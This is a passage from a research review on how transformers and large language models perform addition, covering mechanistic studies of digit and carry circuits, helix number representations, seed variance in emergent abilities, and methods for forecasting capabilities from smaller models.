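For the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits and keeps the last digit of the result. Another checks whether the hundreds digits produce a carry, sum to 9 or do neither. The remaining head checks whether the tens digits produce a carry. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, each with one correct answer digit. Quirke and Barez believe that the feed-forward layer has memorised all 60, but they did not test this. When they ablated the heads on sums without carries, losing the head that adds the digits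 raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while losing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

This method misses some carries. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, so the thousands digit depends on the units, which none of the three heads uses. The network did badly on such sums, as expected from the analysis. When Quirke and colleagues later reproduced the network, their copy got about 12,600 of a million test sums wrong.

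### One method in many small networks

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks to add, subtract or do both. Nearly all had two or three layers, and a typical one had about 10 million parameters. The researchers made hard cases, such as long carry chains, more common in 60% of the training examples. On problems of up to 13 digits, 29 of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes per million in each operation they had learned.

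The second layer seems to have been necessary. Giving the one-layer network more heads or more sums with long carries did not lower its final loss. Using two layers with two heads didn't lower it either, and the smallest network that did had two layers with three heads. This is an effect of size, but it applies to networks that write the highest digit first. One-layer AdderBoard entries handle long carries by writing the lowest digit first.

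The researchers then worked out an algorithm from the accurate networks. It gives each column a carry status: 1 (always carries), 0 (never carries) or U (uncertain, because the digits sum to 9). The units column is never uncertain because nothing can carry into it. For 2647 + 1358:

| Column | Digits | Last digit of their sum | Carry status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 2 + 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 6 + 3 | 9 | U |
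| Tens | 4 + 5 | 9 | U |
| Units | 7 + 8 | 5 | 1 |

To find the carry into the thousands, the algorithm combines the statuses of the columns to the right, going from left to right. It keeps its current status unless that is U, in which case it takes the next column's status. It reads the second number one digit at a time. After the 3, the status is U. After the 5, it is still U, because the tens are uncertain too. After the 8, it changes to 1, so the thousands digit is 3 + 1 = 4. The same rule gives a carry into the hundreds and the tens, so both digits become 0 and the answer is 4005. If the second number had been 1352, the status would have changed to 0 at the units and the answer would have been 3999.

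An automated search found parts for every step of the algorithm in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In a closer study of four of them, changing only the deciding carry changed the expected answer digit and no other. The researchers also kept just 48 of the 152 parts of a five-digit network, counting a head or feed-forward layer once for each position, and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random parts instead. With a harsher replacement, the original 48 parts retained 62%.

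The networks don't follow the algorithm in every detail. The algorithm determines every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign, but in the networks the final carry values become readable only later, as the networks write the answer. Quirke and colleagues also could not show that any single attention head selects the digit that decides a carry.

### Many simple rules in large models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for a similar algorithm in four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that there was none. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and none had extra training on arithmetic. Each number in the test problems was a single token, so a model had to produce the whole answer in one step.

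A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers worked out the answer. In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for this. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron responded because the result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single pattern was enough to give the answer. Combining a pattern for results from 150 to 180 with one for results ending in 8 would still leave 158, 168 and 178, so more patterns are needed to single out 158.

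Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test it, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. The problems the models got wrong matched more of these neurons on average than the ones they got right, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. The neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less on the problems the models got wrong.

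The researchers also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. The rules built up gradually, and there was no sign that they had replaced a different method. But the researchers started with the first copy that was already good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, so the study can't show whether the ability first appeared suddenly or gradually.

### Numbers on a helix

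Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too, along with Llama 3.1 8B, but they did find an algorithm. They used all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to their analysis, the models represent a number a by its size and by its position on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The position on each circle repeats every T numbers. A circle combined with a straight line forms a helix, like the thread of a screw.

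Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with T = 10, one starts at 6 and moves nine steps, past the top, to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with T = 100, the same sum ends at 95. Ganesan's five-parameter design also uses a cosine to drop the tens.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it the wrong first number and then inserted the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score 86% as much as inserting the model's own vector for the right number did. Inserting a fitted polynomial with as many terms raised it only 37% as much. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer.

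Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they could not isolate this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they accept that the clock method may be only one of several that a model uses at once.

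### Separate paths for different digits

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described another arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Modular Arithmetic* summarises it as two paths, one that estimates the size of the result and one that works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path gives roughly 92. The second uses the memorised fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it calculates. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

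*Modular Arithmetic* reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. It tests this by replacing the activity of one digit's neurons with their activity from another addition. For example, if the circuits are separate, a model adding 347 + 231 should answer 573 instead of 578 when its units neurons are given their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the replacement produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%.

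None of the sums used to find these circuits involved a carry, and without carries the digits of a sum are independent. A follow-up test patched in units-digit neurons from 347 + 415, which has a carry. The model's answer shifted mostly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. So something else in the model probably handles the carry.

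### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In all these accounts of large models, the last digit and the approximate size of the answer contribute separately. The accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. For example, a neuron that responds to even results fits both the helix, where it follows the circle with T = 2, and the bag of heuristics. In a small exploratory check, *Modular Arithmetic* found such a neuron in the units circuit of Llama 3, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit.

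Nikankin and colleagues regard the repeating patterns as only part of a looser collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark regard them as parts of a single algorithm. The digit circuits include about 60% of the neurons in each layer they cover in Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient. These figures measure different things, since a neuron can respond to a digit without being needed for the answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

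Carries are the least understood part of how models add. Dalton objects that studies that leave them out may find circuits that are incidental to how a model adds. The helix avoids carries for small numbers, because the circle with T = 100 gives the tens and units together, but a model adding longer numbers still has to pass carries from one token to the next. Wen and colleagues found that a language model's internal vectors cluster by the answer digit and, within each cluster, separate by the incoming carry. This pattern suggests where to look for the carry but doesn't show how the model computes it.

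### Size, text or tokens

The networks of Quirke and colleagues differ from the language models in much more than size, so the comparison doesn't show that small networks learn a clean algorithm while large ones learn rough rules. The small networks trained only on arithmetic, with extra training on the hardest carries, and they read and wrote one digit at a time. The language models learned from general text, and most of those in these studies treat a short number as one token.

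Some evidence counts against size as the explanation. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of rules in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and *Modular Arithmetic* found digit circuits in both. Stronger evidence comes from one-layer Transformers trained from scratch on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Researchers first described the clock method in these networks, so this trigonometric method requires neither a large model nor training on general text. But modular addition suits a circular representation unusually well, so these networks don't show what a small one would learn from ordinary sums.

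Tokenisation may matter as much as text. The networks trained on modular addition also read each number as a single token. *Modular Arithmetic* found a different pattern in Gemma 2, which writes one digit at a time. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit, it had a large circuit for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models with single-digit tokens.

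Researchers could test whether size or training data explains the difference in methods by training a small and a large Transformer on sums alone, and another such pair on general text containing the same sums. All four would need the same tokeniser and answer format. If the two large models used one method and the two small ones another, size would be the likelier cause. If the methods differed by training data instead, the data would be the likelier cause. Repeating the experiment with a different tokeniser would test whether the tokeniser explains the difference.

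The models would also have to add about equally well before anyone inspected them. A small model trained on ordinary text may not be able to add at all, so the text would have to contain many more sums than usual. Researchers would also need to inspect every model with the same methods, including on sums with long carries. So far, they have studied small and large models using different problems and different definitions of what counts as a part of a model.

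### What inspection and testing can miss

Researchers can easily mistake a partial circuit for a complete one. Nikankin and colleagues located their circuits using only problems that the models got right. Ablation can also miss parts that back each other up, because removing just one changes nothing. Quirke and colleagues had this problem with a network that added and subtracted six-digit numbers. With only the parts they had identified, the network kept about half its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers, and less on those with negative answers. Restoring about ten overlooked parts raised both accuracies to at least 94%.

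Testing more sums cannot fully replace inspecting the network. One of the five-digit networks made no mistakes in a million test sums, but that result is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7 in a million, or about 37,000 wrong answers among the 10 billion possible sums.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove how serious this problem can be in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They ask how many correctly answered examples are needed to rule out every faulty network of a given design. For some functions, a modest number is enough. But if the design gains one attention head and six extra numbers per position, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with input length.

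The proof constructs faulty networks that are hard to detect. It selects t of the input's binary digits, which can form 2ᵗ patterns. For each pattern, the extra head allows a network that works normally except on some inputs with that pattern. Since every input contains exactly one of the patterns, a test example can expose at most one of these networks. Ruling them all out therefore takes at least 2ᵗ examples, which is more than a million when t is 20. Accepting a fixed percentage of errors makes certification much easier, but that percentage can still amount to an enormous number of wrong answers.

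The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce such networks. To find out, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 Transformers for each of three number lengths to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. Each network first had to pass extensive checks without an error. On a larger test, 1 of the 150 networks for 8-bit numbers still made mistakes, as did 10 of the 150 for 10-bit numbers and 44 of the 150 for 12-bit numbers.

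The faulty networks typically made only a few mistakes, and the ten in the 10-bit group had no mistakes in common. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all ten networks. A random sample would have needed about three million examples, or 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing the same. Knowing how a network works can make it easier to choose the right examples, as it did when Quirke and Barez traced their network's errors to carries that began outside the three columns it used.

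## Repeated training runs: emergence as a change in the odds

OpenAI trained each size of GPT-3 only once, and with one run per size, researchers can't separate the effect of size from the effect of luck. To do that, they have to train the same network many times and change only the random seed.

Chance affects how well networks add numbers longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues trained their 25-million-parameter network ten times on the same examples in the same order, with different starting parameters each time. All ten runs added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. They also combined three sets of starting parameters with five orders of the training examples. The order alone made a large difference, although some starting parameters did well in almost any order.

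Training a model with billions of parameters many times takes too much compute, so most experiments of this kind use small networks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studies a network with 11,856 parameters that learns modular arithmetic. Such networks sometimes start solving new problems long after they have learned their training examples. Ootani measured how often this happens across many random seeds, whereas earlier work had usually reported a single run.

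### How luck can look like a threshold

Suppose that small, medium and large networks learn to add long numbers in 10%, 40% and 80% of training runs, and that every run either succeeds or fails completely. (These figures are invented.) A researcher who trains one network of each size would get one of these results:

| Small | Medium | Large | What the curve suggests | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
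| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The ability emerges at the large size | 43% |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The ability emerges at the medium size | 29% |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | None of these sizes is enough | 11% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Size makes no difference | 3% |
| Any other combination | | | A larger network does worse than a smaller one | 14% |

Nearly three-quarters of researchers would see a sharp threshold, but they would disagree about where it is. None of them would see the steady rise from 10% to 80%.

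Repeating each run a few times doesn't necessarily help. A researcher who trains three networks per size and reports the median score will report a success whenever at least two of the three succeed. That happens 3% of the time at the small size, 35% at the medium size and 90% at the large one, so the median makes the rise look steeper than it is. The average score, or the share of runs that succeed, doesn't have this problem.

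### Two hundred runs for each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with real networks in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, which they revised in 2026 and retitled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. A different team, whose first author is also called Zhao, wrote *Shattered Compositionality*.

In their main task, the networks added numbers marked with index hints, the labels that help a network match digits, and wrote the answer's lowest digit first. The researchers trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. In one series, they kept six layers and varied the number of attention heads per layer from one to 12. In the other, they kept eight heads per layer and varied the number of layers from one to 12. Judging by their dimensions, the networks had between 0.3 million and 42 million parameters. The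 researchers trained each size with 200 seeds and tested every run on 64,000 sums.

All the runs failed at the smallest sizes. At many of the larger sizes, the scores were mostly either very low or very high. The researchers counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the sums right. This threshold is lenient, but its exact value should matter little when most runs score far above or far below it.

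With one exception, the share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common score stayed low, then jumped at the size where success became slightly more likely than failure. A single run is most likely to land near the most common score, so a curve with one run per size will usually show a jump too.

The researchers also drew curves for individual seeds, using a second task in which a network counts from one number to another. They picked the two most extreme curves from 250 seeds. One jumps suddenly between two neighbouring sizes, and the other is almost straight. The same seed generates unrelated starting parameters for networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws, like a row in the invented example.

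Making a network larger can also lower its odds of learning a task. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks on the counting task, the share of successful runs fell over a range of widths before recovering, while the successful runs kept getting more accurate. Someone who looked only at average accuracy might have missed this difference and concluded that wider networks were worse at counting.

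### The smallest size that works

Some runs first learned to add at three layers in one series and at two heads in the other, but most runs at those sizes still failed. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so the point where it jumps can overstate how large a network must be to learn addition.

To find where the first successes appeared, Zhao and colleagues compared the scores at each size with those at the largest size, using the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large groups of runs, one sorts both lists of scores, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and calculates

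distance = √(average of the squared differences between paired scores)

The distance dropped sharply at three layers and at two heads, then changed more gradually. If only one or two runs had succeeded at those sizes, the distance would hardly have moved, so a sizeable share must have succeeded as soon as any did, which is the exception to the gradual rise. Repeated runs still show a threshold here, a size below which no run succeeded, but it is smaller than the size at which the usual curve jumps.

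Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task, but it can't be expressed as a parameter count. A six-layer network with two heads and about 1.2 million parameters sometimes succeeded, while a one-layer network with eight heads and about 3.1 million parameters never did. It's also unclear whether the second head itself made the difference, because each extra head also made the network's vectors longer. The minimum depth is slightly uncertain too, because an appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest split.

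The minimum number of layers also depends on how researchers present the task. Cho and colleagues gave digits with the same place value the same position number, and their one-layer networks learned to add 200-digit numbers after training on 30-digit sums. The three-layer minimum therefore applies to Zhao and colleagues' method, not to adding long numbers in general.

Even for that method, the true minimum may be lower. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The researchers also used the same learning rate (which controls how far each training step changes the parameters) for every size, and the small networks may have needed a different one.

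Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small language models are particularly sensitive to such settings. They trained models with many randomly chosen combinations of settings and measured how many came close to the lowest loss possible at that size. The share rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for those with 134 million. At these rates, a 90% chance of finding a good combination would take about 28 random attempts for the smaller model and seven for the larger. Although these models learned to predict text rather than to add, the result suggests that failure with one combination of settings is weaker evidence against a small network than against a large one.

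### Two clusters under a continuous score

Scoring by exact match could in principle have created the two clusters, just as it can exaggerate jumps between model sizes. Over a 41-digit answer, modest differences in per-digit accuracy between runs could look like a split into successes and failures.

Zhao and colleagues checked this with a score that has no pass mark. For each test sum, they took the token of the answer that the network found hardest, then averaged over all sums:

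score = average over sums of (lowest probability given to any correct token)

They also used a version with losses, in which each sum counts by its highest per-token loss.

They chose the hardest token because errors were rare, so an average over the whole answer would hide them. Suppose a network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999 in 40 places and 0.01 in one. Its average loss is only 0.11, but its highest loss is 4.6. For a network that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999 everywhere, both losses are 0.001. The highest loss separates the two networks far more clearly, and it still changes smoothly as the probabilities improve.

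The runs still formed two clusters under this continuous score, but they should have formed one if exact match alone had caused the split. In many sums, the failed runs were badly wrong about at least one digit, not just slightly less accurate than the successful runs. This is evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain every such jump. It doesn't show that GPT-3's scores jumped for the same reason, since GPT-3 learned from general text and wasn't being tested beyond a fixed training length.

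One explanation for the clusters is that the training examples fit more than one rule. Zhao and colleagues tested this with English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, you move the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front. A network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, while the test sentences fitted only the correct one.

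The researchers trained 80 networks for each setting. Most six-layer networks got every test sentence right, but some got every one wrong. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. Extra size therefore widened the range of results in both directions. The training data also changed the odds. When 10% of the sentences the networks practised copying had a structure that favours the correct rule, average accuracy rose from nearly zero to 80%, although some networks still learned the wrong rule.

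The same explanation could apply to addition, because short sums don't determine how a network should treat longer ones. But the researchers did not identify the rules learned by the networks that failed at addition.

### Repeated runs of language models

To study a larger model without training it from scratch hundreds of times, Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the parameters of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained it further on a mixture of news articles and practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. They did this with 80 different sets of random parameters, and with 20 for a version three times as large.

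These models' accuracies on MMLU fell into clusters. Their losses on MMLU did too, and showed clusters among the weaker models that were not visible in the accuracies. But their losses on the training text formed one smooth group, so the models that did badly on MMLU were not simply worse at everything.

This experiment is a limited substitute for full training runs, and it doesn't involve arithmetic. All 80 copies started with the same parameters in all the other layers, so they kept most of what the model had learned from its original training. MMLU also tests whether a model can answer in the required format, and the researchers attribute the sudden gains to that skill. The experiment may therefore show only that chance affects how a model relearns to express what it knows.

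Full training runs have so far given less dramatic results. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model ten times from scratch, changing only the starting parameters. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and 4.1% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The standard deviation was about half a percentage point on both tests. Neither test showed any sign of a separate group of successful runs.

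The runs may have ended too early to show a jump. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its MMLU accuracy and the probability it assigned to the correct answer both jumped at around 800 billion tokens. They trained that model only once. With other seeds, the jump might have come at the same point, much later or not at all. Finding out would take repeated runs past 800 billion tokens.

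van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated full training runs of smaller models. They added nine new seeds to the existing run for each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both of them at the largest size, and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked.

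But models with similar scores often gave different answers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers, agreement between runs of the same size was about 0.5. The average score across many questions can therefore be stable from run to run even when the models have learned very different things.

### Sudden gains and sparse attention

Baherwani and colleagues looked for those differences in the Pythia models, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the input was the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and the model had to predict the 9. They counted the ability as learned if 9 was the model's most probable next token at the end of training.

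All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the task, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between seeds. The success rate at each size therefore depends on when in training the models are checked, and a run counted as a failure may have needed more time.

The sudden improvement coincided with changes in attention. The relevant heads at first spread their attention almost evenly over the text, then concentrated it on a few tokens, a pattern known as sparse attention. The task requires two kinds of head. One attends to the previous token, so the position of the first 9 also records that an 8 came before it. When the model reaches the second 8, another head uses that record to locate the 9 and copy it.

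To test whether attention caused the improvement, the researchers took two saved copies of the same model, the last that failed at the task and the first that succeeded. They ran the earlier copy with the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later one and changed nothing else. This raised the probability of the correct answer most of the way to the later copy's level, though replacing the patterns of a single head was not enough. Apparently, the rest of the earlier copy could already do its part of the task once it had the right attention patterns.

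The researchers chose the 16 heads because each raised the probability on the same example, which guaranteed some improvement but doesn't explain why the improvement was nearly complete. A more important limit is that the tasks were simple and none involved arithmetic. Different examples of the same task also improved at different times, so a model's average score would rise less abruptly than its score on any one example.

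Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain mathematically why such learning is slow and then sudden. In their simplest case, the answer depends on just one token out of T. Attention starts out uniform, so that token gets only 1/T of the weight and the network learns little about how to use it. As long as the network can't use the token, it also has little reason to attend to it more. Once it makes some progress on either, each improvement speeds up the other and the loss drops quickly. The time before the drop grows roughly in proportion to

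T × √d

where d is the number of values that describe each token. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly doubles the wait. The exact relationship was different in a standard two-layer Transformer, but longer texts still delayed the drop, and repeating the relevant token brought it forward.

This may be relevant to the adders because, according to Zhou and colleagues, index hints let a network find matching digits with the same kind of paired heads that the Pythia models used to copy the 9. A network that failed on 40-digit sums might have learned a form of this lookup that worked only up to 35 digits, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues tested that.

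Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models succeed more often because each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern. As a rough illustration, if each of H heads had an independent chance q of finding it, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − (1 − q)ᴴ

If q is 5%, a network with one head has a 5% chance of finding the pattern, compared with 34% for eight heads and 81% for 32. The chance rises gradually with the number of heads, even though each network either finds the pattern or doesn't.

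A network can have more heads without having more parameters. In a further experiment, networks learned to tell whether the sum of three particular digits in a row of 16 zeros and ones was odd or even. The researchers kept the length of the vectors at 128 and divided them among more and more heads. A network with 128 tiny heads learned the task quickly, while networks with eight or 12 layers failed at a task that one layer could solve. On another task, heads that small slowed learning, so the best number depends on what the network has to compute. Changing the training examples can also improve the odds of success. Zarechnev and Claude found that with a new mix of sums, their tiny adders succeeded with every seed they tried.

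## Forecasting: can small models predict what large ones will do?

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. The most direct test is to use small models to forecast when a larger one will start to add. If the forecast is correct, the ability is predictable, even if it appears abruptly.

Researchers can already forecast a language model's loss on general text fairly well. Lourie and colleagues use the standard formula

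loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from smaller models. The researchers estimated them from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the formula at 268 million. It was accurate only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With four combinations, the pattern didn't show at all.

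A loss forecast alone isn't enough to predict when a model will be able to add. Addition problems make up very little of general text, so a model could get much better at them while its average loss hardly changed.

### Plotting ability against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens and tested copies saved during training. On 12 tests, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

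GSM8K is the closest of these to arithmetic, but its problems also require reading and several steps of reasoning, so plain sums might have a different threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could learn a narrow pattern such as numerical addition while still predicting the rest of its training text poorly.

A threshold in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed model size, because more training data also lowers the loss. Du and colleagues' six-billion-parameter models still scored close to chance on the four tests after training on up to 250 billion tokens, but a model of that size passed the threshold after training on three trillion. The researchers therefore propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This definition still includes a jump in ability but doesn't require a model to be large.

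Du and colleagues also dispute some of the evidence that a smoother metric removes the jump. On four-option questions, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75 (lower is better), though neither has learned anything about the questions. An early improvement in the Brier score may therefore mean just that a model has become less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues suspect that in the mirage paper's Brier-score results for LaMDA, only the largest model did better than guessing.

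The loss threshold is seriously limited as a forecasting method because Du and colleagues identified the threshold from models that had already passed it. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their tokeniser and training text, so another developer couldn't simply reuse it.

### Measuring very low success rates

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will score zero on an ordinary test. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) estimated such low pass rates by having a model answer the same question until it had been right once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. They then divided the number of correct answers by the number of attempts.

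They trained two series of models, with sizes from 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters, and used the six smaller models in each series to forecast the largest. Like the pᴸ model, their formula multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens. If the loss on each token falls as the same power of model size, then

pass rate = exp(−c / Nᵅ)

where c and α are constants. Plotting ln(−ln(pass rate)) against ln N should then give a straight line, which one can extend to a larger model.

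One of their tests was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These are the pass rates they report for two of the problems, with a last row that comes from fitting the formula to the rates above it:

| Parameters | Easier problem (%) | Harder problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 0.4 | 0 |
| 109 million | 5.1 | 0 |
| 241 million | 35.1 | 0 |
| 499 million | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| 892 million | 56.8 | 0.19 |
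| 1.54 billion | 79.7 | 0.81 |
| 2.45 billion (forecast) | 81 | 1.6 |

For the easier problem, the best straight line gives c = 0.43 and α = 0.8 when N is in billions. The forecast is therefore

exp(−0.43 / 2.45⁰·⁸) ≈ 0.81

The forecast for the harder problem uses only three data points because the smallest models never solved it. For problems like this, Hu and colleagues also used the model's loss on a correct solution to estimate the pass rate. They then averaged the forecasts for all the problems. They predicted a pass rate of 5.987% for the first series, and the 2.45-billion-parameter model achieved 5.990%.

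Such a close match must be partly luck. The same method's forecasts were too high by 2.9% on HumanEval for the second series, 1.7% on questions about dates, and 19% on identifying films from emoji. When the researchers fitted one curve to the average pass rate instead of one to each problem, the errors ranged from about 9% to 21%. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the forecast, and its pass rates were still between 0.3% and 6%. The method successfully forecast small gains, but these models had not yet reached the steep part of the curve.

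The formula failed on eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster as the models grew, so a straight line fitted to the small models' results would have underestimated the larger ones. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They could fit a curve to these results afterwards, but they had not predicted them.

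They also considered why improvement might accelerate. They prove that if each step of a task follows the formula, needing several steps in a row can't explain the acceleration, because the step that improves most slowly eventually limits the whole answer. They suggest instead that a model may have more than one way to solve a task. Small models might rely on a method that improves slowly with size, until a better method overtakes it in larger models. The small models' results would then show little sign of the better method.

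GPT-3's published scores on two-digit addition show the same kind of acceleration. Fitting the formula to the six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters gives these forecasts:

| Parameters | Forecast (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 13 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 26 | 100 |

This comparison is rough because each score reflects a single training run and one answer per problem. But the forecasts are far too low, so anyone who had extrapolated the smaller models' scores this way in 2020 would have been surprised by the larger models' scores. Wei and colleagues' claim holds for this simple kind of extrapolation.

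### Fine-tuning a small model to see further ahead

Fine-tuning a small model can reveal abilities that prompting misses, as it did with three-digit addition in Ada, the small GPT-3 model. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this kind of result into a forecasting method. They found that with fine-tuning, an ability appears in weaker models, and that with more examples it appears in weaker models still. They measured this shift for several amounts of data to estimate how capable a model would need to be to show the ability with almost no fine-tuning.

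They describe a model's score as flat until the loss falls to a threshold T, then rising in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(T − loss, 0)

where B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

T(n) = k × (log n)ᵅ + C

After estimating the constants, they set n to the number of solved examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which gives a forecast for a model with no fine-tuning.

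Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fine-tuned saved copies of the three-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance, then compared the forecasts with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 loss of the true one.

They then removed the best copies to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked using models trained with roughly a quarter of the compute at which the ability first appeared. On CommonsenseQA and on CoLA, a test of judging grammar, it needed about half. One forecast for GSM8K failed even though forecasts from weaker and stronger models succeeded.

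A margin of 0.1 in loss can mean a large difference in model size. In a further experiment, the researchers forecast when Meta's Llama 2 models would start to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers predicted that the threshold was at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because no Llama 2 model is that large.

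They also did not test plain addition. Ada's success suggests that the method might work for it, but Ada needed detailed scratchpads, and a forecaster who had used only plain sums would have seen almost no sign of the ability.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a predictable quantity turns into an unpredictable score. For each question in twelve multiple-choice tests, they measured how closely various scores followed training compute across the models in each of five families.

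On a test called ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, as the usual scoring does, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. Marking each answer as right or wrong reduced the share further.

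Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has 0.6, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of the most likely wrong option as well as that of the correct one, and variations in the wrong options' probabilities don't cancel out over many questions. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options.

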